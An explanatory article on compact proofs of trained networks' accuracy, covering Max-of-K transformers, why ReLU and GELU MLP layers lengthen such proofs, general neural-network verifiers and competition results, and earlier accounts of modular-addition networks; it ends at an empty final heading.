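# MLP nonlinearities as the bottleneck in compact proofs of model performance

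## What is a compact proof of a model's performance?

A compact proof is a mathematical guarantee about how well a particular trained neural network performs, and it takes less computation to check than running the network on every possible input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. It draws on mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to work out a network's algorithm from its internal numbers. Someone who knows the algorithm can handle large groups of inputs as a single case, which shortens the proof.

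Earlier formal verification of neural networks mostly concerned local robustness, meaning whether the output stays stable when a given input changes slightly. Other work proves statements about performance on all inputs, but for training procedures rather than for a particular trained network. A compact proof covers the performance of one network, with fixed weights, on all inputs.

The MLP layer, which applies a nonlinear function to its inputs, has been the hardest part of a network to treat this way. In an interview with Filan (2025), *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross said of this work that "the hardest parts of the network to compress seem to be the non-linearities."

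### The parts of a small transformer

The networks are tiny versions of the transformers behind current language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed vocabulary. In a language model the tokens are pieces of words, and in the toy versions they are whole numbers. An embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and adds a second vector that marks the token's position.

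*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a 2021 article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, describes a transformer as containing a series of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Each layer takes its input from a running set of vectors, called the residual stream, and adds its output back to it. A one-layer transformer has a single block.

The attention layer moves information between positions. It computes a score for each token in the sequence, uses a function called softmax to turn the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentiated scores. The MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies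 by a second matrix. The numbers that go through the nonlinear function are the layer's neurons. The simplest nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Many language models use GELU, a smooth function with a similar shape. The unembedding matrix then turns the final vector into logits, one score for each possible answer. The network predicts the answer with the highest logit.

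Training sets the entries of all these matrices, which are called weights. Reverse-engineering a network means deriving from its weights a description, which a person can follow, of what each part computes and how the parts together produce the answer. Researchers usually test such a description by ablation, in which they overwrite the parts of the network that the description leaves out and check whether performance drops. Good performance after ablation is evidence for the description, but only for the inputs and replacement values tested.

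### A program and an argument

The theorem that Gross and colleagues set out to prove has the form

E[ f(l, M(t)) ] ≥ b

Here M is the network, t is an input, l is the correct answer, and f is a score for the network's output. The left side is the average score over a stated distribution of inputs, and b is the proved bound. In their paper, f is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and all inputs are equally likely, so b is a lower bound on accuracy.

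The proof has two components. C is a program that takes the network's weights and returns a number. Q is a pen-and-paper argument that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the true average score. Running C on the weights of M gives b, and the record of that run together with Q is the proof. Since Q must hold for every possible set of weights, a mistaken idea about how M works leads to a low bound rather than a false one. What someone has learned about M is used only in choosing C.

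The slides *Compact Proofs* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) include the full code for the simplest C, which is a few lines long. The program counts the network's correct predictions over all possible inputs and divides by the number of inputs. Q is then almost empty, because the program's output is the accuracy by definition.

Proof length means the amount of computation needed to run C, because the length of Q is negligible compared with the number of weights in any network of interest. Gross and colleagues measure both how fast this computation grows as the network and its inputs get larger and how many arithmetic operations it takes on the actual models.

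A proof's length does not include the work of finding it. "We normally don't count the time that you spend studying the network," Gross told Filan. Some of the proofs use a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple pieces in order of size, and for this step the length includes only the work of verifying that the pieces make up the matrix. This is a sensible definition of length, since a short proof that took a year to find is still short. But the uncounted work matters in practice. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the difficulty of writing such proofs, which people had until then written by hand, as the key bottleneck for larger models.

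The word "proof" needs two qualifications. Nobody has checked the arguments Q with a proof assistant, software that verifies proofs mechanically, although Gross says that one could. Q also deals with exact real numbers, whereas C runs on a computer that rounds. The authors sketch how to bound the difference but leave the work for later.

### Tightness, and what a bound has to beat

Tightness is the ratio of the proved bound to the true accuracy. A bound is vacuous when it is no better than one you could state without looking at the model. The trivial proof has negligible length and shows only that accuracy is at least 0%. The brute-force proof runs the model on every input, which gives a perfectly tight bound but requires the longest proof.

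Running a model on some of the inputs, and assuming it gets the rest wrong, proves a lower bound on its accuracy. This bound rises in a straight line with the number of inputs run, so for a model that is nearly always right, running half of them can prove an accuracy of about 50%. This takes no understanding of the network, so the line serves as the baseline. An explanation of the network is useful if it yields a bound above the line for the same amount of compute.

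To get above it, one has to make a claim about inputs that have not been run, and that claim must account for the unexplained parts of the network. In an ordinary ablation, the researcher replaces these parts with zeros, averages, or values from some other input. A proof must instead allow for any values they could take. Gross and colleagues therefore describe a proof as a pessimal ablation, in which the unexplained parts take the values that hurt performance most. Working out the worst values for each input separately would save no computation, so they construct a smaller set of artificial inputs, each at least as hard for the network as the real inputs in its group, and show that checking those is enough.

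Unexplained dimensionality is meant to measure how much understanding a proof contains, with lower values indicating more understanding. It counts the free parameters that one would still have to fill in by inspection to describe the model's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure are right. A component that the proof treats as a black box, with 64 possible inputs and two output numbers for each, adds 128 to the count.

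### Finding the largest of four numbers

The first case study was Max-of-K, the task of finding the largest of K whole numbers. Gross and colleagues used K = 4 and a vocabulary of 64 tokens, the numbers from 0 to 63, which makes 64⁴ or about 16.8 million possible inputs. They kept K at 4 because a longer sequence would have made the brute-force proof infeasible. They trained 151 models that differed only in the random seed, each on 384,000 random sequences, under 2.5% of the total. Average accuracy over all inputs was 0.9992.

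Each model is a one-layer transformer with a single attention head (one set of attention weights), vectors of 32 numbers and no MLP layer. Write h for the embedded tokens, one row for each position, and h_last for the last row. The logits are then

softmax( h_last Q Kᵀ hᵀ / √d ) · h V O U + h_last U

where d is the vector size, U the unembedding, and Q, K, V and O the four matrices of the attention head (this Q has nothing to do with the argument Q above). The softmax term fixes how much weight each token gets. The product h V O U fixes what each token adds to the logits in proportion to its weight. The last term is a direct path around the attention layer, and it contributes very little.

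The algorithm read off the weights is short. A token's attention score rises by about 1.24 for each step up in the number, so after the softmax each number gets roughly 3.4 times the weight of the number below it. The attention head then copies tokens, which means that a token raises its own logit more than any other, except for the very smallest numbers. The order of the sequence hardly matters. Average accuracy was 0.9993 after deleting the part of the attention scores that depends on position.

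From this they built 102 proof strategies. The table below shows representative ones. In the growth rates, v is the vocabulary size and k is the sequence length. The bounds are averages over the 151 models, and the values in the last two columns are rounded to the nearest power of two.

| Proof | Growth rate | Proved accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | vᵏ⁺¹kd | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
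| Cubic | v³k² | 0.9531 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Best sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Same, without the "mean+diff" trick | v²k² + v²d | 0.349 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The 2³⁰ in the first row is simply the size of the full table of behaviour, 64 logits for each of 64⁴ inputs.

The cubic proof requires remarkably little insight into the network. As Gross put it to Filan, one only needs to know that the network finds the answer by attending to a single token, and everything else is an error term. The proof uses the fact that attention outputs a weighted average. It simplifies a sequence by keeping the largest number, m, and the final token fixed, and replacing the remaining numbers, the distractors, with copies of just one of them or of m. If the model answers correctly on every simplified version of a sequence, it answers correctly on the original, because a mixture of distractors can do no more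 damage than the worst of them alone. The simplified sequences vary only in their largest number, final token and distractor, so the number of cases grows as v³ however long the sequence is.

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it certifies is less than five percentage points lower. With the same number of operations, checking inputs one at a time would certify fewer than one in a million of them.

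A proof with complexity below v³ can't consider all three quantities together, so it has to take worst cases over parts of the calculation separately, and those worst cases may assume different inputs. Suppose one term is 0 when a token is A and 10 when it is B, and another term is 10 for A and 0 for B. Their sum is always 10, but minimising each term separately gives 0, because it allows the token to be A in one term and B in the other. The "mean+diff" trick moves the average of one term into the other before taking the minimum. It recovers the 10 exactly in this example, and on the real models it doubles the bound from 0.349 to 0.702 with about the same amount of computation.

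The other sub-cubic strategies do worse, some of them because the proof must assume that small leftover terms in the attention circuit all push in the wrong direction. Two of the variants in the paper's main table prove an accuracy of about 0.0000034, or some 57 sequences out of 16.8 million, which is vacuous. No strategy shortened the part of the proof that covers the network's copying step. The researchers found no efficient way to bound this step without multiplying out its matrices, and they suspect that this is because they do not fully understand how it works.

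### How far the results support the idea

Gross and colleagues conclude that shorter proofs both require and provide understanding. The table gives this some support, since shorter proofs tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. But 100 of the 102 strategies are variants of a single design, made by combining a few options at three points in the calculation, so they are far from 102 independent tests. Gross and colleagues themselves call the correlation suggestive.

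Across all strategies, proofs that use more understanding of the model have worse bounds. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* attributes this to compression, which is lossy unless the description of the model is perfect. Among proofs of the same kind, the reverse holds. Several of the sub-cubic proofs treat the table of attention scores as if it had one simple pattern, in which scores rise with the size of the token. The closer a model comes to that pattern, the tighter its bound. In the class of proofs where this trend is clearest, closeness to the pattern accounts for about 40% of the variation in the bound between models.

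The method's advantage over brute force is clearer on longer sequences. "Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" applies the same strategies to another 604 models, with K up to 20. For Max-of-20, the brute-force proof would need about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which by the paper's estimate is 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and gave an average bound of 88.4%.

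These numbers can be used as a guarantee of the model's performance or as a way to judge the explanation behind the proof, since a poor explanation of the network should lead to a long proof or a loose bound. Gross told Filan that the project began with the first aim and "morphed" into the second because proofs were so hard to get. Others have adopted the second aim, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to judge the accuracy and simplicity of explanations found by other methods.

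Max-of-K is an easy test of explanations in general, though. Softmax is the only nonlinear step in these models, so one can multiply everything else out in advance into a few small tables, which keeps the cubic proof's compute low. None of the models had an MLP layer. The paper lists this as a limitation and announces follow-up work on one-layer transformers with ReLU MLPs, trained on modular addition.

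## Why does a nonlinear layer make a proof longer?

In the follow-up paper, *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 59, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. They describe nonlinear layers such as MLPs as the "leading asymptotic bottleneck" to compressing small transformers. "Asymptotic" means the claim is about how fast proof length grows, not how tight the bound is.

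Linear layers are easy to handle in a proof because they can be merged. Multiplying a vector by one matrix and then another gives the same result as multiplying it by their product, so a proof can compute the product once and use it for every input. Yip and colleagues give the example of k matrices of size m × m, which together contain km² numbers. Their product contains only m² numbers and describes the whole chain exactly. With a ReLU between each matrix and the next, the matrices can no longer be merged, and describing the chain takes all km² numbers.

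A description k times as long would not be much of an obstacle on its own. The greater expense arises because the effect of a ReLU depends on the input. For any single input, a ReLU layer does something very simple: it multiplies a neuron's value by 1 if the value is positive, in which case the neuron is active, and by 0 if it is not. An MLP layer with first matrix W_in and second matrix W_out therefore computes

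W_out · D · W_in · x

where x is the input and D is a matrix with these ones and zeros on its diagonal. One could multiply the three matrices together, but the product would hold only for inputs that make the same neurons active. A layer with 512 neurons has 2⁵¹² conceivable patterns of active neurons. Far fewer occur in a small model, since each input produces only one. But without some insight into how the patterns vary, the only way to find the pattern for an input is to run the layer on it.

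Gross similarly told Filan that multiplying out matrices is feasible even in large networks, but that with nonlinearities in between, one has to consider all the ways the nonlinearities might interact. Filan suggested that the check then becomes equivalent to running the whole network on every input, and Gross agreed.

The softmax in the Max-of-K models is also nonlinear, but it lengthened the proof less, because attention only averages and the proof could treat every distractor as if it were the worst one. This doesn't work for an MLP layer, because each neuron takes in a sum over all the tokens and the second matrix combines the neurons with both positive and negative weights. A token that hurts the output through one neuron may therefore help it through another.

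### The cost for addition modulo 59

Each input to Yip and colleagues' model is a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 58, so there are 59² = 3,481 possible inputs. The residual stream has 128 dimensions, and the MLP has 512 neurons. Yip and colleagues fixed the attention weights at ½, so the ReLU is the only nonlinear step between the input and the logits.

Each of the two MLP matrices has 512 × 128 = 65,536 entries. Applying one of them to every input takes 3,481 × 65,536 multiplications, or about 2.3 × 10⁸. In general this brute-force cost grows as

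O(n · d_mlp · d_model)

where n is the number of inputs, d_mlp the number of neurons and d_model the size of the residual stream. Yip and colleagues aim instead for

O(d_mlp · d_model + n)

in which the number of inputs is added to the number of weights rather than multiplied by it. Such a proof reads each weight a fixed number of times and does a fixed amount of work per input. Counting one operation for each gives 65,536 + 3,481, or about 6.9 × 10⁴, some 3,300 times fewer than brute force. The O notation leaves out constant factors, so this ratio is only a rough guide. Yip and colleagues call the target the information-theoretic limit, which makes sense, because a weight that the proof never reads could have any value at all. They did obtain a loose bound in linear time for the central part of the layer.

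The ReLU accounts for only part of the brute-force computation. The input to each neuron is the sum of one part that depends on the first number and one that depends on the second, so a careful checker can compute these parts once for each of the 59 numbers and add them as needed. After the ReLU, every pair of numbers needs its own calculation, because applying the ReLU to each part separately and adding the results can give the wrong output. For example, if the two parts are 3 and −2, the neuron outputs ReLU(1) = 1, but the separate results add up to 3.

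Yip and colleagues merge the second MLP matrix with the unembedding into a single 59 × 512 matrix. Computing the logits from the neurons for all 3,481 pairs then takes 3,481 × 512 × 59 multiplications, about 1.05 × 10⁸. Without the ReLU, one could multiply everything out into a 59 × 59 table and find the logits for any pair by adding two of its columns. Starting from the same per-token parts, building that table takes 59 × 512 × 59 multiplications, about 1.8 million. With the ReLU, this step therefore takes exactly 59 times as many multiplications.

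That factor is the vocabulary size, and it is larger for longer inputs. For sequences of k tokens from a vocabulary of v, the linear calculation still needs only one column per vocabulary token, whereas the nonlinear one needs a separate evaluation for each of the vᵏ sequences. The ratio is vᵏ⁻¹. For the main Max-of-K models, which take four tokens from a vocabulary of 64, it would be about 260,000. MLP layers dominate the length of a proof because the computation for an unexplained MLP layer is multiplied by the number of possible inputs, while the computation for the linear parts depends on the size of the network and its vocabulary.

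The argument compares a linear layer with an MLP layer that the proof treats as a black box. A proof that exploits some regularity among the neurons can be much shorter, so the argument doesn't show that every proof about an MLP must be so long. The saving has no practical use at this size, since a modern computer does a few hundred million multiplications in well under a second. The model is a test case for methods that would have to work where brute force is infeasible.

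### Intervals, lines and cases

Researchers in formal verification have general methods for handling nonlinear layers without knowing the network's algorithm. The simplest is interval propagation, which replaces every number in the network with its lowest and highest possible values and carries both through the layers. One calculation covers a region of inputs and takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes.

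Interval propagation can give loose bounds even with two neurons. For x between −1 and 1, the sum ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals the absolute value of x, so its true range is [0, 1]. Interval propagation bounds each term between 0 and 1 separately, which gives a range of [0, 2] for the sum, but x would have to be 1 and −1 at once for the sum to reach 2. The sub-cubic proofs for Max-of-K lose accuracy in the same way when they minimise two terms separately. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, such errors can add up.

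Linear relaxation preserves how the terms depend on x by bounding each ReLU between two straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these upper bounds cancels x and gives 1, which is the true maximum of the sum. Because the bounds are linear, one can again multiply matrices through them, which the ReLU had prevented.

The drawback of linear relaxation is the gap between the lines and the function. At x = 0, the upper line for ReLU(x) is at ½, while the true value is 0. This gap didn't loosen the bound on the sum, but it does loosen the bound on ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x. That expression is 0 for every x, but the best that linear relaxation can prove is that it lies between −½ and ½.

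Splitting into cases removes the gap. If x is positive, ReLU(x) is x and ReLU(−x) is 0. If x is negative, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is −x. Both functions are linear in each case, so the calculation is exact.

| Expression, for x in [−1, 1] | True range | Intervals | Linear relaxation | Two cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | [0, 1] | [0, 2] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x | 0 | [−2, 2] | [−½, ½] | 0 |

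Two cases are enough here because both neurons switch at the same point. In general, a network with n ReLUs can require 2ⁿ cases, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, report that this exponential growth also occurs in practice if each ReLU is encoded as an either/or. Their algorithm, Reluplex, delays the splitting. It lets a ReLU's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU function, fixes these violations as it searches, and splits on only some of the ReLUs. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out that the number of cases may still grow exponentially in the worst case.

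Complexity theory gives a reason to expect this. Katz and colleagues state that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A set of test problems in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single ReLU layer is enough to make verification this hard. Each problem encodes an instance of 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem that asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses. Half of the network evaluates the clauses, and the other half checks that every input is either 0 or 1. The clauses can all be satisfied exactly when some input produces a certain output. A fast method for verifying all one-layer ReLU networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

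Proof length depends on how long it takes to show that no such input exists, which amounts to showing that the formula has no solution. Most complexity theorists expect that some formulas have no short proof of this kind. But the result is about the hardest possible networks, and trained networks may be easier. It does not apply to addition modulo 59, where one can list all the inputs.

### How far general verifiers reach

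Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Verifying the aircraft problems originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The 2026 competition allowed about two minutes for each problem.

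The strongest tools combine relaxation with splitting. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in both 2025 and 2026, first computes linear bounds for the whole network. Where these are too loose, it splits the problem into cases and computes tighter bounds for each. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 by proving the property and 1,182 by finding a counterexample.

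SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the same competition, gives some idea of how much the splitting contributes. It searches for counterexamples and then tries linear relaxation, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but proved only 544 properties. The comparison is imperfect because SuperSimple took part in 17 benchmarks against the winner's 24 and ran on a machine without a graphics processor. Still, one would expect relaxation alone to do worst on proofs, because a loose bound can easily make a proof fail without affecting the search for counterexamples.

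These tools handle networks far larger than any that a compact proof has covered. The largest network in the 2026 benchmarks is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Transformers are harder to verify. The benchmark's designers shrank its vision transformers to two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters to make verification feasible.

But most of the problems concern local robustness, typically around a single image. The answer covers infinitely many inputs, all close to that image, and the tool has to start again for the next image. Ladner and colleagues describe such a test on six image classifiers, with 10,000 images for each and up to 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 ran out of time, although the developers had trained these networks specifically to be provably robust.

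A compact proof of accuracy must use less computation than one forward pass per input, whereas a robustness check spends many forward passes' worth of computation on the surroundings of a single input. Adding up robustness results therefore does not give a compact proof, however good the verifier is. Applying a general method to all inputs at once makes the region as large as possible and the intervals and relaxation gaps as wide as possible, so the tool has to split the region into a great many cases to tighten the bounds. Gross described the earlier state of the art to Filan as "interval propagation and case analysis."

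Some properties in the competition must hold over the whole input space. In the cersyve benchmark, the tools have to verify safety conditions for control systems in every possible state, using networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. Even here, the tools check whether a condition always holds, not how often a network is right. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, call neural network verification "an open problem," and the 2026 report repeats the phrase.

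### ReLU and GELU

No compact proof appears to cover GELU, the smooth alternative common in language models. The proof by Yip and colleagues is for ReLU. GELU is the function

GELU(x) = x · Φ(x)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a number drawn from the standard normal distribution is below x. GELU never differs from ReLU by more than about 0.17. One could therefore prove something about a GELU layer by pretending it is a ReLU layer and allowing for the difference, but the proof would have to assume that the differences at all the neurons add up in the worst way.

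Splitting a ReLU's input range at zero makes it exactly linear on each side, but GELU is not linear on any interval, so splitting only tightens the lines that bound it. GELU's second derivative is at most about 0.8 in magnitude, so on an interval of width w the curve stays within about 0.1w² of the straight line between its endpoints. Halving the interval cuts this margin to a quarter, but repeated halving never brings it to zero.

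A smooth function may be no harder in other respects. Yip and colleagues approximate the sum over neurons by an integral, and their error bound relies on a limit to how steeply the function inside the integral can change. The slope of GELU always lies between about −0.13 and 1.13, so such a limit exists for GELU too. Gross also told Filan that the symmetry argument behind the proof is "largely invariant in what the non-linearity is."

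One step in the ReLU proof does not carry over to GELU, though. For any positive c, ReLU(cx) = c · ReLU(x), so doubling the input doubles the output. Yip and colleagues use this to pull out of the ReLU a factor that depends on the difference between the two numbers, so that the remaining calculation depends only on their sum and the sign of that factor. GELU doesn't scale this way, since GELU(1) is about 0.84 but GELU(2) is about 1.95 rather than 1.68. In a GELU network, the difference between the two numbers would change the shape of the function being integrated as well as its size, and the proof would have to bound the error for all of those shapes.

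## What did earlier accounts of modular addition networks leave unexplained?

Small networks trained on modular addition are a standard example of successful reverse-engineering. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still presents them as a case where analysis "recovers the learned algorithm." The accounts behind this reputation describe the MLP layer's inputs and outputs in detail, but explain much less about how the layer computes the outputs from the inputs.

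### The clock algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, they trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They claim to "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm that such networks learn.

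The algorithm works like a clock. It places each number a at the point (cos ka, sin ka) on a circle, where k is 2π/p times a whole number called the frequency. To add two numbers, it adds their angles, and full turns drop out, just as three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The sum of the angles comes from the identity

cos(k(a+b)) = cos ka · cos kb − sin ka · sin kb

and a similar one for the sine. The logit for each candidate answer c is then proportional to cos(k(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

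With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35 the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two cosines separates it from the right one. The network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Nanda and colleagues first tested how well these formulas fit. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the logits, over all pairs and all candidate answers. The matrix that maps neurons to logits consists almost entirely of five cosine and five sine patterns, with a remainder below 0.55% of its size. Each of these ten patterns takes one combination of the neurons as input, and the expected cosine or sine of k(a+b) explains 93.2% to 98.2% of that combination's variance. For 433 of the 512 individual neurons, a quadratic polynomial in sines and cosines of a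 single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance.

They then changed the network and measured its loss, which is low when the network gives the right answer a high probability. Guessing uniformly would give a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their polynomials | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten combinations of neurons | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
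| Remove those ten combinations | 5.27 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |

This is good evidence about what the MLP layer outputs. Deleting everything the description leaves out even improved the loss, and four more networks with different random seeds gave similar results, each using three or four frequencies.

The identity requires products such as cos ka · cos kb, but a ReLU neuron can't multiply its inputs together. Some of the multiplication happens in the attention layer, where two of the four heads multiply an attention weight by a vector, both of which depend on the input numbers. For the MLP layer, Nanda and colleagues fitted polynomials to the neurons' outputs on every pair of numbers. The fits show that the right products are present in the output, but not how the neurons produce them by adding inputs and replacing negative sums with zero. The polynomials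 also don't describe 79 of the neurons well.

### The pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues asked what happens when attention can't help with the multiplication. They trained networks to add modulo 59 and compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights were constant. Yip and colleagues later used the constant-attention design.

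The two networks behaved differently. The clock formula treats the two inputs asymmetrically when one asks how a small change to each embedding would affect a logit. The constant-attention network treated them almost identically, with an average similarity of 99% between the two effects, against 33% for the ordinary transformer. In the constant-attention network, the logit of the correct answer also depended strongly on the difference a − b, which the clock formula does not contain. Zhong and colleagues explained both observations with an algorithm in four steps:

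1. The embedding places a and b on a circle, at (cos ka, sin ka) and (cos kb, sin kb).
2. Attention averages the two points. The result is the point at half the summed angle, (cos(k(a+b)/2), sin(k(a+b)/2)), multiplied by cos(k(a−b)/2).
3. The MLP layer doubles the angle, which gives |cos(k(a−b)/2)| · (cos(k(a+b)), sin(k(a+b))).
4. The output matrix compares this with (cos kc, sin kc) for each c, so the logit is |cos(k(a−b)/2)| · cos(k(a+b−c)).

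A clock face shows why the third step is necessary. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the midpoint between 6 and 10 lies in the direction of 8. Both pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, yet their midpoints are on opposite sides of the centre. Doubling the angle takes both to 4, because 2 + 2 = 4 and 8 + 8 = 16, which is 4 modulo 12. In general, the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, and the regions closest to each line look like two opposite slices of a pizza.

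The weakness is the factor |cos(k(a−b)/2)|, which shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Two numbers can't be exactly opposite when p is odd, but for p = 59 the factor still falls to about 0.03. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the embedding to a single circle, accuracy dropped to 32.8%, with no correct answers at certain values of a − b. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%.

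The network also had three accompanying circles, each at twice the frequency of one of the main circles. Because the embedding already contains the doubled angle, averaging the two points is enough, and the contribution to the logit is

−cos(k(a−b)) · cos(k(a+b−c))

When two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, the first cosine is −1, so this term supports the right answer most strongly where the main term vanishes. Accuracy was 100% with all six circles.

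The compensation helps explain two measurements that seem to conflict. With one main circle isolated, the pizza formula explains about 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75%. Yip and colleagues found the reverse for the logits of a complete constant-attention network, where the clock formula explains 98% and the pizza formula 86%. They trace the difference to smaller components at twice each neuron's main frequency, which contribute a term of the same form as the accompanying circles. The pizza formula therefore describes the main component well, but the clock formula fits the whole network's logits better.

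The third step is the only one that needs the MLP layer. Yip and colleagues object that Zhong and colleagues checked this step by listing the layer's outputs for all inputs, which treats the layer as a black box. This objection is a little harsh, because Zhong and colleagues had an idea of how ReLUs could double an angle. They point out in an appendix that |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and a pair of ReLUs can compute an absolute value. But this approximation is off by up to 0.17, and they report that trained networks use a more complicated combination.

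They examined one such combination in a related network with two ReLU layers, the second of which turned out to be unnecessary. For one circle, they wrote out the weights of the 44 neurons involved and plotted one weighted sum of their outputs against the angle t. The curve was close to 8 cos(2t + 2), a cosine of the doubled angle. This explains much more than a list of outputs would, because it reduces the layer's input from a pair of numbers to a single angle. But it doesn't explain why the 44 terms add up to a cosine, and it puts no limit on the error. The plot also covers only the case where the factor |cos(k(a−b)/2)| equals 1. Each neuron adds a constant between 0.085 and 0.273 before the ReLU, so halving the other inputs doesn't exactly halve the output, and the curve could have a different shape when the factor is small.

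Both algorithms also assume that the embedding forms circles. Zhong and colleagues found that only 34% of their one-layer transformers with perfect validation accuracy had circular embeddings by their strict criterion. The share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left the non-circular networks for later study.

### What an exhaustive check is worth

For networks this small, running the MLP layer on every input gives a fully reliable description of what the layer does, but as a proof it is brute force. Yip and colleagues call such a description a "null interpretation", one that provides no understanding of how the layer works internally.

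This judgment applies the standard of compact proofs, which nobody had proposed when the two papers appeared. Nanda and colleagues wanted quantities that would track how the algorithm formed during training, and for that they only needed to know which frequencies the network used.

### A formula for squared activations

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) did give a formula for the whole calculation, but for an MLP without attention in which each neuron squares its input instead of applying a ReLU. Squaring produces the missing product directly, because (A + B)² = A² + 2AB + B². If A and B are cosines, 2AB equals the cosine of the sum of their angles plus the cosine of the difference.

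In Gromov's formula, each neuron's weights are cosines of a single frequency, shifted by a phase. The neuron has phases φ₁ and φ₂ for the two input numbers and φ₃ for the output, and they satisfy

φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃

Under this condition, the phases cancel in the term that contains n + m − q, where n and m are the inputs and q is a candidate answer. When q is correct, that term adds up across all neurons. Every other term has a phase that varies randomly from neuron to neuron, so its contributions mostly cancel. The useful term grows like N, the number of neurons, and the rest only like √N, so accuracy improves with width.

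The same weights also work with ReLU and GELU, but reaching 100% accuracy takes a wider layer with ReLU and a very wide one with GELU. Gromov shows this numerically and says he has no analytic proof. A ReLU doesn't expand into a sum of products, so the algebra that works for squares doesn't apply.

Gromov claims "complete interpretability" of what the networks learn. Yip and colleagues reply that he showed only that trained networks' weights are roughly single-frequency, not that the networks follow his formula. But he also plotted φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ for trained neurons and found the values strongly concentrated around zero, which is direct evidence for the phase condition. He doesn't report how much of a trained network's output the formula explains, however, and he notes "quite a bit of noise" in the final weights. He also found that training adjusts the phases so that the unwanted terms cancel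 better than they would at random. This helps accuracy, but it means an argument based on independent random phases doesn't directly apply to the trained network.

### Phases and proofs since 2025

Later work has strengthened the case for the phase condition. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) finds that, in each neuron of a trained two-layer network, the output phase closely matches the sum of the input phases, and that the input phases are spread evenly around the circle across neurons. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses how the phases come to satisfy the condition during training, and extends its theory from squared activations to ReLU. The condition also holds in the constant-attention transformers, where both numbers pass through the same weights. A neuron's two input phases are therefore equal, and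 its output phase should be twice that value, which is almost exactly what Yip and colleagues measured.

The shape of the weights is less settled. According to *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), the input weights of trained ReLU MLPs tend towards square waves, which jump between two values, rather than smooth cosines. If the weights were perfect square waves, describing them with a single cosine would miss about 19% of their variance.

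There are now also proofs for ReLU. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* proves that networks built from cosines or square waves with random phases become perfectly accurate as their width goes to infinity. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a similar result for cosine weights whose output phase is the sum of the input phases. These theorems supply the kind of proof that Gromov lacked. But they apply to networks constructed with ideal weights and guarantee perfect accuracy only in the limit, so they don't bound the error of a trained network with 512 neurons and imperfect weights.

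### One algorithm or two?

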